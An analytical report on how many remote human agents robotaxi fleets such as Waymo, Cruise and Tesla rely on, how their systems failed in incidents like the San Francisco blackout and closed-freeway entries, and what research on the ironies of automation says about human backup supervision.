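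**Under those assumptions, this is the most help agents could give, not an estimate of how much they give.** The real rate could be far lower if agents spend most of a shift waiting, or higher if they are busy more than half the time. The 70 include the team that deals with collisions and the police, which leaves fewer people for routine questions. The calculation excludes requests that the car resolves without an agent.

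The website Human Progress reproduced a comment from the newsletter *Understanding AI* that 70 people is "a surprisingly small number" for such a fleet. Another extract on the site concludes from the ratio of 43 cars per person that the system handles "the vast majority of driving situations on its own". The ratio does show that people aren't driving the cars remotely, because nobody can drive 43 cars at once, but it doesn't show that help is rare. If each session lasted 15 seconds, the 70 people could help more than three times per ride.

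The figure of 43 also somewhat overstates how many cars each agent supports at once, because it includes cars that are parked or charging. Four million miles a week is only 8 mph per car, averaged over day and night. If a car on the road averages 15 mph, about 1,600 are driving at once, or 23 for each agent. The number of agents also needs adjusting, because keeping 70 seats filled around the clock takes nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, or one for every ten cars in the fleet. Which ratio to use depends on whether you care about an agent's workload or the company's wage bill.

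Waymo has grown a lot since February. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, put its California rides alone at about 357,000 a week in September, nearly the whole company's weekly total in February. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, noted that Waymo keeps exact fleet sizes private, so outsiders can't update the ratio precisely.

Hubbard also reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If the same had been true of the whole fleet in February, a limit of one request per 11 miles would become about one per 6 miles with a passenger. A company that wants to look independent of people will prefer to count all the miles.

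### The people in the depot and on the road

Remote agents are a small part of the workforce. Waymo told Markey that their number "pales in comparison" to the hundreds of local jobs its service creates in the cities it serves, including mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, security guards, and service staff who get cars ready for passengers. The company meant this as a point in its favour, and for employment it may be, but it also means that the figure of 70 leaves out most of the people behind the fleet.

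Some of the work exists because there is no driver. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) reports a depot worker's account of what passengers leave on the back seat, including human faeces and worse. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) attributes such behaviour to nobody being in the car to deter it. A taxi driver would see the mess at once and often clean it up. Waymo needs a remote agent to check whether a car is clean and a depot worker to clean it.

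A driverless taxi still drives autonomously if people clean and repair it. Ordinary taxis need cleaners and mechanics too, and nobody thinks of them as drivers. But if the claim is about saving labour, the count should include cleaners, because a taxi driver's job includes more than driving and somebody still has to do the rest.

Roadside staff are closer to the driving. If a car can't continue, Waymo tells passengers that a team will reach them within a few minutes, and a support agent stays on the line until then. One stranded car can therefore occupy several people, none of whom is handling requests for guidance from the software. A ratio of cars to remote agents would miss most of this work.

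### Cruise and the military drones

At Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, the number of workers per car depended heavily on which workers were counted. The figures became public in November 2023, shortly after Cruise suspended driverless service. *The New York Times* reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise told CNBC that its cars triggered a remote session every four to five miles, that these sessions took up 2–4% of the cars' time on the road, and that it had roughly one remote agent for every 15 to 20 cars.

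The same company had either 1.5 people per car or about one person per 15 cars. Both figures can be true because the first counts the whole operations staff and the second counts only the remote agents on duty. Critics will tend to quote the first figure and the company the second.

Cruise's numbers are also a check on the assumption that Waymo's agents are busy half the time. If an agent covers 15 cars and each car is in a session 2% of the time, the agent is busy for 30% of a shift. With 20 cars and 4%, the agent is busy for 80%. Half falls between these, so it is a reasonable guess for a robotaxi company in 2023, though Waymo may operate quite differently.

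Waymo's 43 cars per agent is more than double Cruise's figure, but the two companies may not have counted the same cars. If Cruise counted only cars on the road, the fairer comparison is with Waymo's roughly 23 moving cars per agent, which is a much smaller improvement. The companies have not defined their terms well enough for anyone to be sure.

Military drones needed far more people. In 2011 David Cloud reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that the US Air Force estimated that it took about 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours and about 300 for the larger Global Hawk. An F-16 fighter, which has a pilot on board, needed fewer than 100 per mission. The drone figures cover several shifts and include many people who maintained the aircraft or studied its video, so they aren't comparable to Waymo's 70. But they do show that taking the pilot out of the cockpit can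 leave a larger crew on the ground, partly because an aircraft that stays up all day records more video for people to study.

The ratio of operators to vehicles may also reflect the law more than the machine's abilities. According to the second *Human Progress* extract, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and have since relaxed the rule. A company following that rule might have needed far fewer operators without it. But Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's account of remote assistance, reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide do use remote driving, which takes much more of an operator's attention.

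### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. In March 2026, Electrek estimated from social media sightings that four to eight cars were running there without a monitor, though still under remote supervision. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics, 2026) reports Tesla's own figures, which are that it now has more than 1,000 two-seat Cybercabs in Texas and that its robotaxis have covered over 10 million autonomous miles. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, although Waymo was still driving seven times as many nationally.

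Nobody outside Tesla can work out its ratio of cars to remote staff. Markey asked how many operators worked at each site. In its letter, Tesla named the sites, Austin and Palo Alto, but did not give the numbers.

The letter gives more detail about what the operators may do. They can give advice, change the car's path, unlock its doors, reboot its systems or nudge it a short distance. They may drive it remotely only after everything else has failed. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that a badly placed car can be moved without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

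Five crashes under remote operators have come to light through reports to NHTSA:

- In Austin in July 2025, a car would not move forward. The operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In Austin in January 2026, an operator who had taken over to help with navigation hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In Houston in May 2026, a car hit a tree stump.
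- In Dallas in August 2026, a car was stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The operator moved it forward and touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph.
- In Austin in August 2026, an operator steering through an alley hit a dumpster at about 1 mph.

The first two became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both cars had a safety monitor and no passengers.

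Companies file crash reports only after a crash, so a remote operator who frees a car without hitting anything does not appear in them. This alone explains why every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*. Electrek itself had acknowledged in July that Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators intervene, so nobody can calculate a crash rate, and the five crashes could have come from 50 takeovers or 50,000.

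Comparing these operators with the software on ordinary roads would also be unfair, because the operators were getting the hardest manoeuvres, on a video link, after the software had failed at them. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the person took over. The crashes do show that Tesla's cars sometimes need a person to drive them. Yet Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two of them only the written description shows that a person was driving.

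Motorhead contrasts this with more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, none of which describes a remote operator driving at the time. The reports are good evidence for the companies' claim that they don't use remote driving, but they reveal little about how often their agents give bad advice. The Waymo that passed the school bus hit nothing, so that kind of mistake would not appear in crash reports.

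Remote driving may become more important as Tesla's fleet grows, because the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. A police officer can't get in and drive it away, as they could with a Waymo. Elon Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that staff free a stuck Cybercab by driving it like a radio-controlled car, according to ifeng.com (2026), relaying CNBC. He added that it would be dangerous to let everybody on the internet do this, and that Tesla is still working on tools for owners. Until those are ready, Cybercab owners will presumably depend on Tesla's staff whenever their car gets stuck.

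### What a falling ratio can hide

A company makes real progress when it needs fewer people per car because its software can handle more situations. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile have fallen materially over time, as one would expect. A service that needed one remote worker for every car would hardly be worth running. Waymo's fleet covers 340 miles for each hour of an agent's time, which critics ignore when they treat its 70 agents as proof that the cars aren't autonomous at all.

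But the ratio can fall for other reasons. The company might shorten its sessions or keep its agents busier. The software might also send fewer requests because its confidence estimates have become too high, so the staffing figures would improve even though the driving had got worse.

An average also doesn't show how much depends on each reply. If only one trip in 10,000 needed a person to get the car out of an ambulance's way, that would still be about 40 trips a week at Waymo's February volume. Axios drew a similar lesson from the shooting in Austin where a police officer had to move a Waymo, since remote help is weakest when a car must move immediately.

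Requests can also arrive together, as they did when a blackout in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. If a tenth of Waymo's 3,000 cars sent a request in the same minute, 70 agents would have 300 requests to handle. At one minute per request, the last car would wait more than four minutes, even though the ratio of cars to agents would be unchanged.

A regulator would therefore learn more from separate counts per million miles of each of the six jobs than from any ratio of cars to staff. For requests that reach an agent, it would also help to know how often the reply changed what the car did and how long the slowest replies took. The companies probably have most of this data already, since several told Markey that they log every session.

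## How to test what happens when the system fails

Suppose two robotaxi companies each have 3,650 cars break down in a year. At one company, ten cars stop every day and roadside staff collect them. At the other, all 3,650 stop at once on the night of an earthquake. Both have the same yearly average, but only the second company's breakdowns could block ambulances across a city.

Average performance is therefore not enough to show whether a system can operate without people. A buyer or regulator also needs to know who notices a failure, whether the fallback is safe where it happens, and who restores service. Waymo's failures in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on all three.

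### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco. Its engineers had programmed them to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The main account of what followed is Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* adds much of what people saw on the streets:

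1. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark.
2. Waymo's cars kept driving, and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.
3. At some signals, the software asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go.
4. So many cars sent these requests together that a backlog formed and replies came late.
5. Cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, which added to the gridlock. The city heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles.
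6. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to get the cars off the road. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Tow-truck operators said they were towing Waymos for hours.
7. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.
8. Waymo began updating the software across its fleet to give the cars information about regional outages, so that they would cross dark signals "more decisively".

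Waymo told Axios that it had coordinated closely with the city throughout. But Lurie said the company responded well once the city had told it about the problems and needed to be more proactive. If Lurie is right, the city was doing some of Waymo's monitoring.

Several experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote agents. Waymo later blamed the backlog, though both could have contributed.

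The software change can support either side of the argument about autonomy. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment. If the cars could already cross safely without an answer, they got stuck because of a precaution they no longer needed. But if agents sometimes stopped a car from making a mistake, fewer checks will mean fewer traffic jams and somewhat more risk at the signals. To tell which is true, an outsider would need to know how often an agent's reply changed what the car did, and Waymo did not give Senator Markey that figure.

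### When every car needs help at once

A modest overload can cause a long wait. Waymo had 70 agents on duty in February 2026. If each request takes one minute, they can clear 4,200 requests an hour. If 6,000 arrive in an hour, for example two from each of 3,000 cars, 1,800 are still waiting when the hour ends. The agents clear 70 a minute, so a new request would wait about 26 minutes.

Even if requests then fall to 2,100 an hour, which alone would keep the agents busy half the time, the agents need another 51 minutes to clear the backlog.

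This example does not reconstruct the blackout. Even if all 7,000 crossings had produced a request, 70 agents could have answered them in 1 hour 40 minutes at one minute per request. So the real requests probably came in sharper bursts, took longer than a minute each, or reached far fewer than 70 free agents, but Waymo has not explained which.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possible cause, which he labels as speculation. Robotaxi companies may have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and delays could then spiral beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. Some of the stuck Waymos were blocking other Waymos. An agent handling the request from the car at the back could not have got it moving until somebody moved the car at the front, which is hard to organise if the system treats each car as a separate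 case.

Staffing that works on ordinary days can fail like this because it depends on requests being independent, so that one car needing help doesn't make another more likely to need it. At 2,100 requests an hour, an average of 35 arrive each minute. If they are independent, chance will rarely push that above 50 and practically never above 70, so 70 agents look like enough. A bigger fleet makes the total more predictable, which lets a company employ fewer agents per car. These calculations don't hold when one cause, such as a blackout, affects every car in a city.

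Under the same assumptions, the overloaded hour and its aftermath would add only about a third of a second to the company's average wait over a year. The company could truthfully report that its agents reply within seconds on average, even though thousands of cars had waited many minutes on one evening.

Drills would be more informative. Philip Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. That makes sense, because 1,000 stalled cars can close a city centre, while ten are only a nuisance.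 A good drill would flood the agents with requests while cutting some mobile connections, since a blackout can do both.

### Whether it is safe to stop

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops, though a company may describe it as the safe option. Stopping on the shoulder of a quiet road is usually fine. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection during a blackout may be in little danger of crashing but still block a fire engine.

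Smith thinks this should affect a car's SAE level. If a Waymo keeps moving safely while it waits for a remote agent, or reaches a minimal risk condition, it belongs at Level 4. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not, Smith considers Level 3 arguably more accurate. Level 3 systems rely on a person to take over, so calling the car Level 3 would amount to admitting that the remote agent is part of the fallback. He has argued for four years that the SAE standard should set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

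Pulling over can also be the wrong response. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Clearing the lane is sensible after most collisions, but this car needed to stay still, and its software had not located the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company eventually stopped operating robotaxis.

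A claim that a car "always reaches a safe stop" is incomplete. A tester should ask to see the fallback in a tunnel, on a railway crossing, in front of a fire station, and with somebody lying next to the wheels.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

In the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside at first responded safely, by stopping and asking an agent in Michigan for advice. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), four other vehicles had already passed the bus when the agent gave the wrong answer. The Waymo acted on that answer and illegally passed the bus, and the car behind it followed.

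The robotaxi companies had assured Markey that their cars would not follow this sort of advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions. Waymo's statement is still true, since it did not say that the system always rejects bad advice. But the Austin case shows that robotaxis can follow dangerous advice. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has published the number of wrong answers that cars received and ignored.

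Testers could deliberately give the car wrong answers on a closed track or in simulation and see what it does. They should include questions that the car cannot answer for itself. Treating some mistakes as worse than others would also help. If the Michigan agent had wrongly said "yes", the car would have waited a little longer, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, though this would add some delay.

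The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent said "no".

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced an earlier group of school bus violations to its own software rather than to bad advice. The cars have features meant to keep them from blocking buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove off to make room. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, two months before the January incident.

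Regulators doubt that the update was enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 and said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations from schools in Austin and six from schools in Atlanta, along with Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citation since March.

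Both statements may be true. The incidents could have become less frequent in the spring, and some violations never lead to a citation. Waymo found the first violation in its recall filing through its own monitoring, not through a citation. It would be easier to judge autonomy if NHTSA separated the cars that passed a bus on their own from those that did so on an agent's advice, because a software fix for one problem may not help with the other.

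### Closed freeways

The Austin car at least detected that something was unclear. In 2026 other Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes, in some cases because their software had not recognised a construction zone at all. The events unfolded as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in six events |
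| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 25 June | Waymo began to resume freeway driving after a software update |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
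| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo had paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too |
| 19 November | Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

The account of the spring events is Waymo's own, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. The three on 9 November brought the autumn total to eleven. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the eleven.

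People outside the company noticed some of these failures. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, wrote that the car had accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks and that police had chased it (SFist, 2026). Slade "felt utterly helpless". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the Waymo on Interstate 280 to make it slow down.

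There is no good evidence that remote agents caused any of this. In its filing, Waymo attributed the spring events to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It mentioned remote assistance only as part of the remedy, which lets agents do more once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. It remains unclear whether agents advised any of the cars in November.

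After the blackout in San Francisco, Waymo reduced the cars' reliance on agents because the cars had been asking for help too often. On the freeways it did the opposite and gave agents a larger role. But a car that misses a construction zone may never ask for help, so the company also has to look for such mistakes in other ways, such as reviewing recorded drives or comparing the cars' routes with lists of road closures.

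Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a pattern that had continued despite earlier fixes. Waymo has a point about the rate, since it says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). But this total doesn't separate freeways from city streets, and the failures were clustered, with 12 of the 13 spring events happening on two days. Every car runs much the same software, so if one misreads a set of cones, the next may well do the same. Human drivers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

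The DMV concluded that the driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the service can resume. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

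Waymo had no finished remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed that recall, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the software update for this recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

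The nationwide pause is itself a fallback, but it relied on human judgment. A regulator and the company's staff, rather than the cars' own software, determined that the cars were unfit for freeways, and they narrowed the operating conditions.

### Waymo's safety record

These failures alone give a misleading picture of Waymo. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

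This is a very strong record. An average American would take about 20,000 years to drive that far. If the estimate for serious crashes is right, Waymo's cars had one such crash for every 20 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Nusca that the public wants automated cars to be "magnitudes safer" than people. Waymo can claim to have met that standard for serious crashes.

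Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. It divides its crashes by its miles, then estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It bases the estimate on police-reported crashes and traffic data from the places where it operates. It adjusts the human figure because city streets have more crashes per mile than rural highways, and because people don't report every minor injury.

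Those adjustments leave room for error, though probably not enough to erase a difference of 95%. Serious crashes nearly always reach the police, so the figure for them depends less on guesses about unreported crashes than the 82% does. Other limits matter more for a claim of autonomy:

- **The human average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers.** Waymo's advantage over a sober, careful driver in a modern car would be smaller.
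- **There is too little data on deaths.** In the US roughly one person dies for every 80 to 90 million miles of driving. Over 270 million miles that comes to about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.
- **Most of the miles probably come from city streets.** Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, so the record is a weaker guide to freeways.
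- **The software changes.** The school bus fault appeared with one release in August 2025, after years of safe driving. The record combines many versions, and the next one could be better or worse.
- **Many failures involve no crash.** The car that passed the Austin school bus, the eleven cars in closed lanes and the stalled cars in San Francisco would add nothing to a count of injuries.

Remote agents were available throughout those 270 million miles, so the figures describe cars and people working together. This is what passengers need to know, since the cars they ride in have the same support. But the figures can't show that the cars would be equally safe without it.

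### Safer than people, but still in need of them

A car can be much better than human drivers at avoiding crashes and still need a person to get it out of an intersection, because the two jobs call for different abilities. Avoiding a crash mostly takes constant attention and quick braking, which a computer with sensors on every side can manage without fatigue or distraction. Recovery may involve talking to a police officer, judging whether a fallen cable is live, or deciding which of five stuck cars to move first.

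A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 required both the car's software and a person to respond. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries, and the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB found that a remote agent then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Even if the software had braked better than any human driver could, someone would still have had to call 911.

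Making a self-driving car more cautious can increase its need for human help. Engineers can make a car less likely to crash by having it stop whenever its software is unsure, but each extra stop may require an agent or a tow truck. Because the crash rate can fall while requests for help rise, regulators need both numbers, along with how long the cars blocked the road.

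## Whether people can still supervise and take over

Someone who backs up a machine has to notice when it goes wrong and respond effectively in time. Automation can make both harder, even if the machine is very good. The classic argument for this is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about process plants, such as chemical works, but takes some examples from aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

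The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away. They can only automate what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks.
2. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.
3. Failures are rare, and people are bad at watching for rare events. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.
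4. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again.
5. Taking over also requires knowledge of what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Somebody who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has had no such preparation.
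6. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so it calls for unusual actions. The operator needs more skill than usual at a time when they probably have less.

Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

A company may install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than people do, then ask a person to check that the decisions are right. The person can't repeat the computer's work in real time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

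These steps rest mostly on reasoning, and some of them don't apply everywhere. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with alarms all day will stay in practice. If a plant can shut down cheaply and automatically, nobody needs to take over quickly. The argument is strongest for machines that work well enough to leave people idle but still need them occasionally.

Bainbridge also worried that automated plants still relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Waymo's remote agents hold driving licences, so they too bring skills learned elsewhere. People who grow up riding in robotaxis might not have those skills.

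The designers in step 1 assume that machines simply replace human effort, a mistake often called the substitution myth. Early researchers listed what people and machines each do best and divided up the tasks accordingly. Bradshaw and colleagues object that every such division creates new ways in which the person and the machine depend on each other. If a computer takes over the steering, the driver has less to do by hand but takes on the new tasks of predicting what the computer will do, recognising its mistakes, and judging when to take the wheel.

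### What the experiments found

The evidence for step 3 goes back to Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report an occasional double step. Bainbridge concludes from this work that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. That slightly overstates the result. Mackworth's volunteers missed more double steps after the first half hour but still caught most of them, though catching most problems may not be enough when supervising a nuclear plant or a car.

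Later experiments tested what happens when a machine fails and a person has to take over. In a 1995 study, people did a navigation task with an expert system, which the researchers then made fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure, a problem researchers call being "out of the loop". People lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the task, which suggests that passively receiving answers was part of the problem.

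A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation from −1 to +1, where +1 means that a measure always rose with more automation.

| What the experimenters measured | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
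| How hard people felt they were working | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve people's performance when the system was working normally and worsen it when the system failed. The correlations measure how consistently this happened, but not how much worse people performed. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of those found that it got worse.

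The trade-off was much sharper when the machine went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. In experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure appears to come from only two experiments.

There are also exceptions, such as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which people's awareness and workload both tended to rise with more automation. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex real work, where systems may behave in ways that no simple task reproduces. It seems safe to conclude that being out of the loop is a real risk, but not to use these results to calculate how large the risk is in a particular control room.

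The findings on drivers depend heavily on what drivers do when automation frees them from driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who turned to other tasks while using automation were less aware than manual drivers. For cars that still require the driver to watch the road, some earlier studies found that drivers looked away much more and others did not, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

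People who take over quickly may also do it badly. Drivers in a simulator could take the wheel within a couple of seconds whether they had five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, but with five seconds they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

Evidence on skill loss in real work is scarcer, but one example comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in a *Lancet* journal on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who had started using AI to help them spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before they began using it and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

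This fits step 4, and it is worrying that it happened so fast to experienced doctors. But the study wasn't randomized, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have lost concentration rather than skill, if they had got used to the AI pointing things out.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This table uses the data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

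| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that is not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
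| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but waits one second without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still waiting | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, notes that, according to records, the operator's phone was streaming a television show.

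The NTSB blamed the crash on the operator's distraction and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also named Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut its operators from two per car to one, according to Fortune (2019), and it had no automated way to check that the remaining operator was watching. By Bainbridge's argument, somebody in this job will eventually stop watching.

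The alert could not have helped, because the car travelled less than 4 metres in 0.2 seconds. Uber had added the one-second wait because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. It had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

Even an alert at the start of that second would probably have come too late. Police calculated that the car could slow at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres from its speed at that moment. Herzberg was about 22 metres away, so the operator would have had to brake fully almost at once. An operator who needed one second to react would have had to see the danger more than two seconds before impact, when the software still expected no collision. The operator could therefore serve as a backup only while watching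 the road unprompted.

### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France 447 had more time than the Uber operator and were paying attention. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the South Atlantic at night with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. They had just warned the cabin crew about turbulence. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed:

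- **At once:** One copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. The speed on the left-hand display had fallen from about 275 knots to 60, which was wrong, and it stayed wrong for 29 seconds.
- **After 11 seconds:** The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. Neither of them started the procedure for unreliable airspeed.
- **After 46 seconds:** The stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The copilot kept pulling it up.
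- **After 97 seconds:** The captain came back. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.
- **After 4 minutes 23 seconds:** It hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had thousands of flying hours, but none of them mentioned the stall warning. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. The BEA points out that a pilot may encounter an approach to a stall only a few times in a career, yet airlines had assumed that pilots would remember how to respond.

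The cockpit's signals also made the problem harder to understand. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a display that shows pilots where to point the nose, reappeared just before the stall warning and indicated a slight climb. The stall warning stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the stall was getting worse. When the pilot finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, which made lowering the nose seem like a mistake.

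The pilots needed practice and clearer information about the aircraft's condition, while the Uber operator needed to look at the road. Being more alert would have helped the pilots little. A company that plans to rely on a person as a backup has to help that person pay attention, stay in practice and understand the machine's condition.

### One error every 20 working days

The same problem can arise in an office. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents. If a system makes one error in 10,000 actions and a person checks 500 actions a day, an error will appear about once every 20 working days.

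If the checker misses 10% of the errors, about one a year gets through and checking prevents the other 11. If the checker misses half, the same 120,000 checks prevent only six. At 30 seconds per check, catching each error then takes about 167 hours of work, compared with 93 hours when the checker misses 10%.

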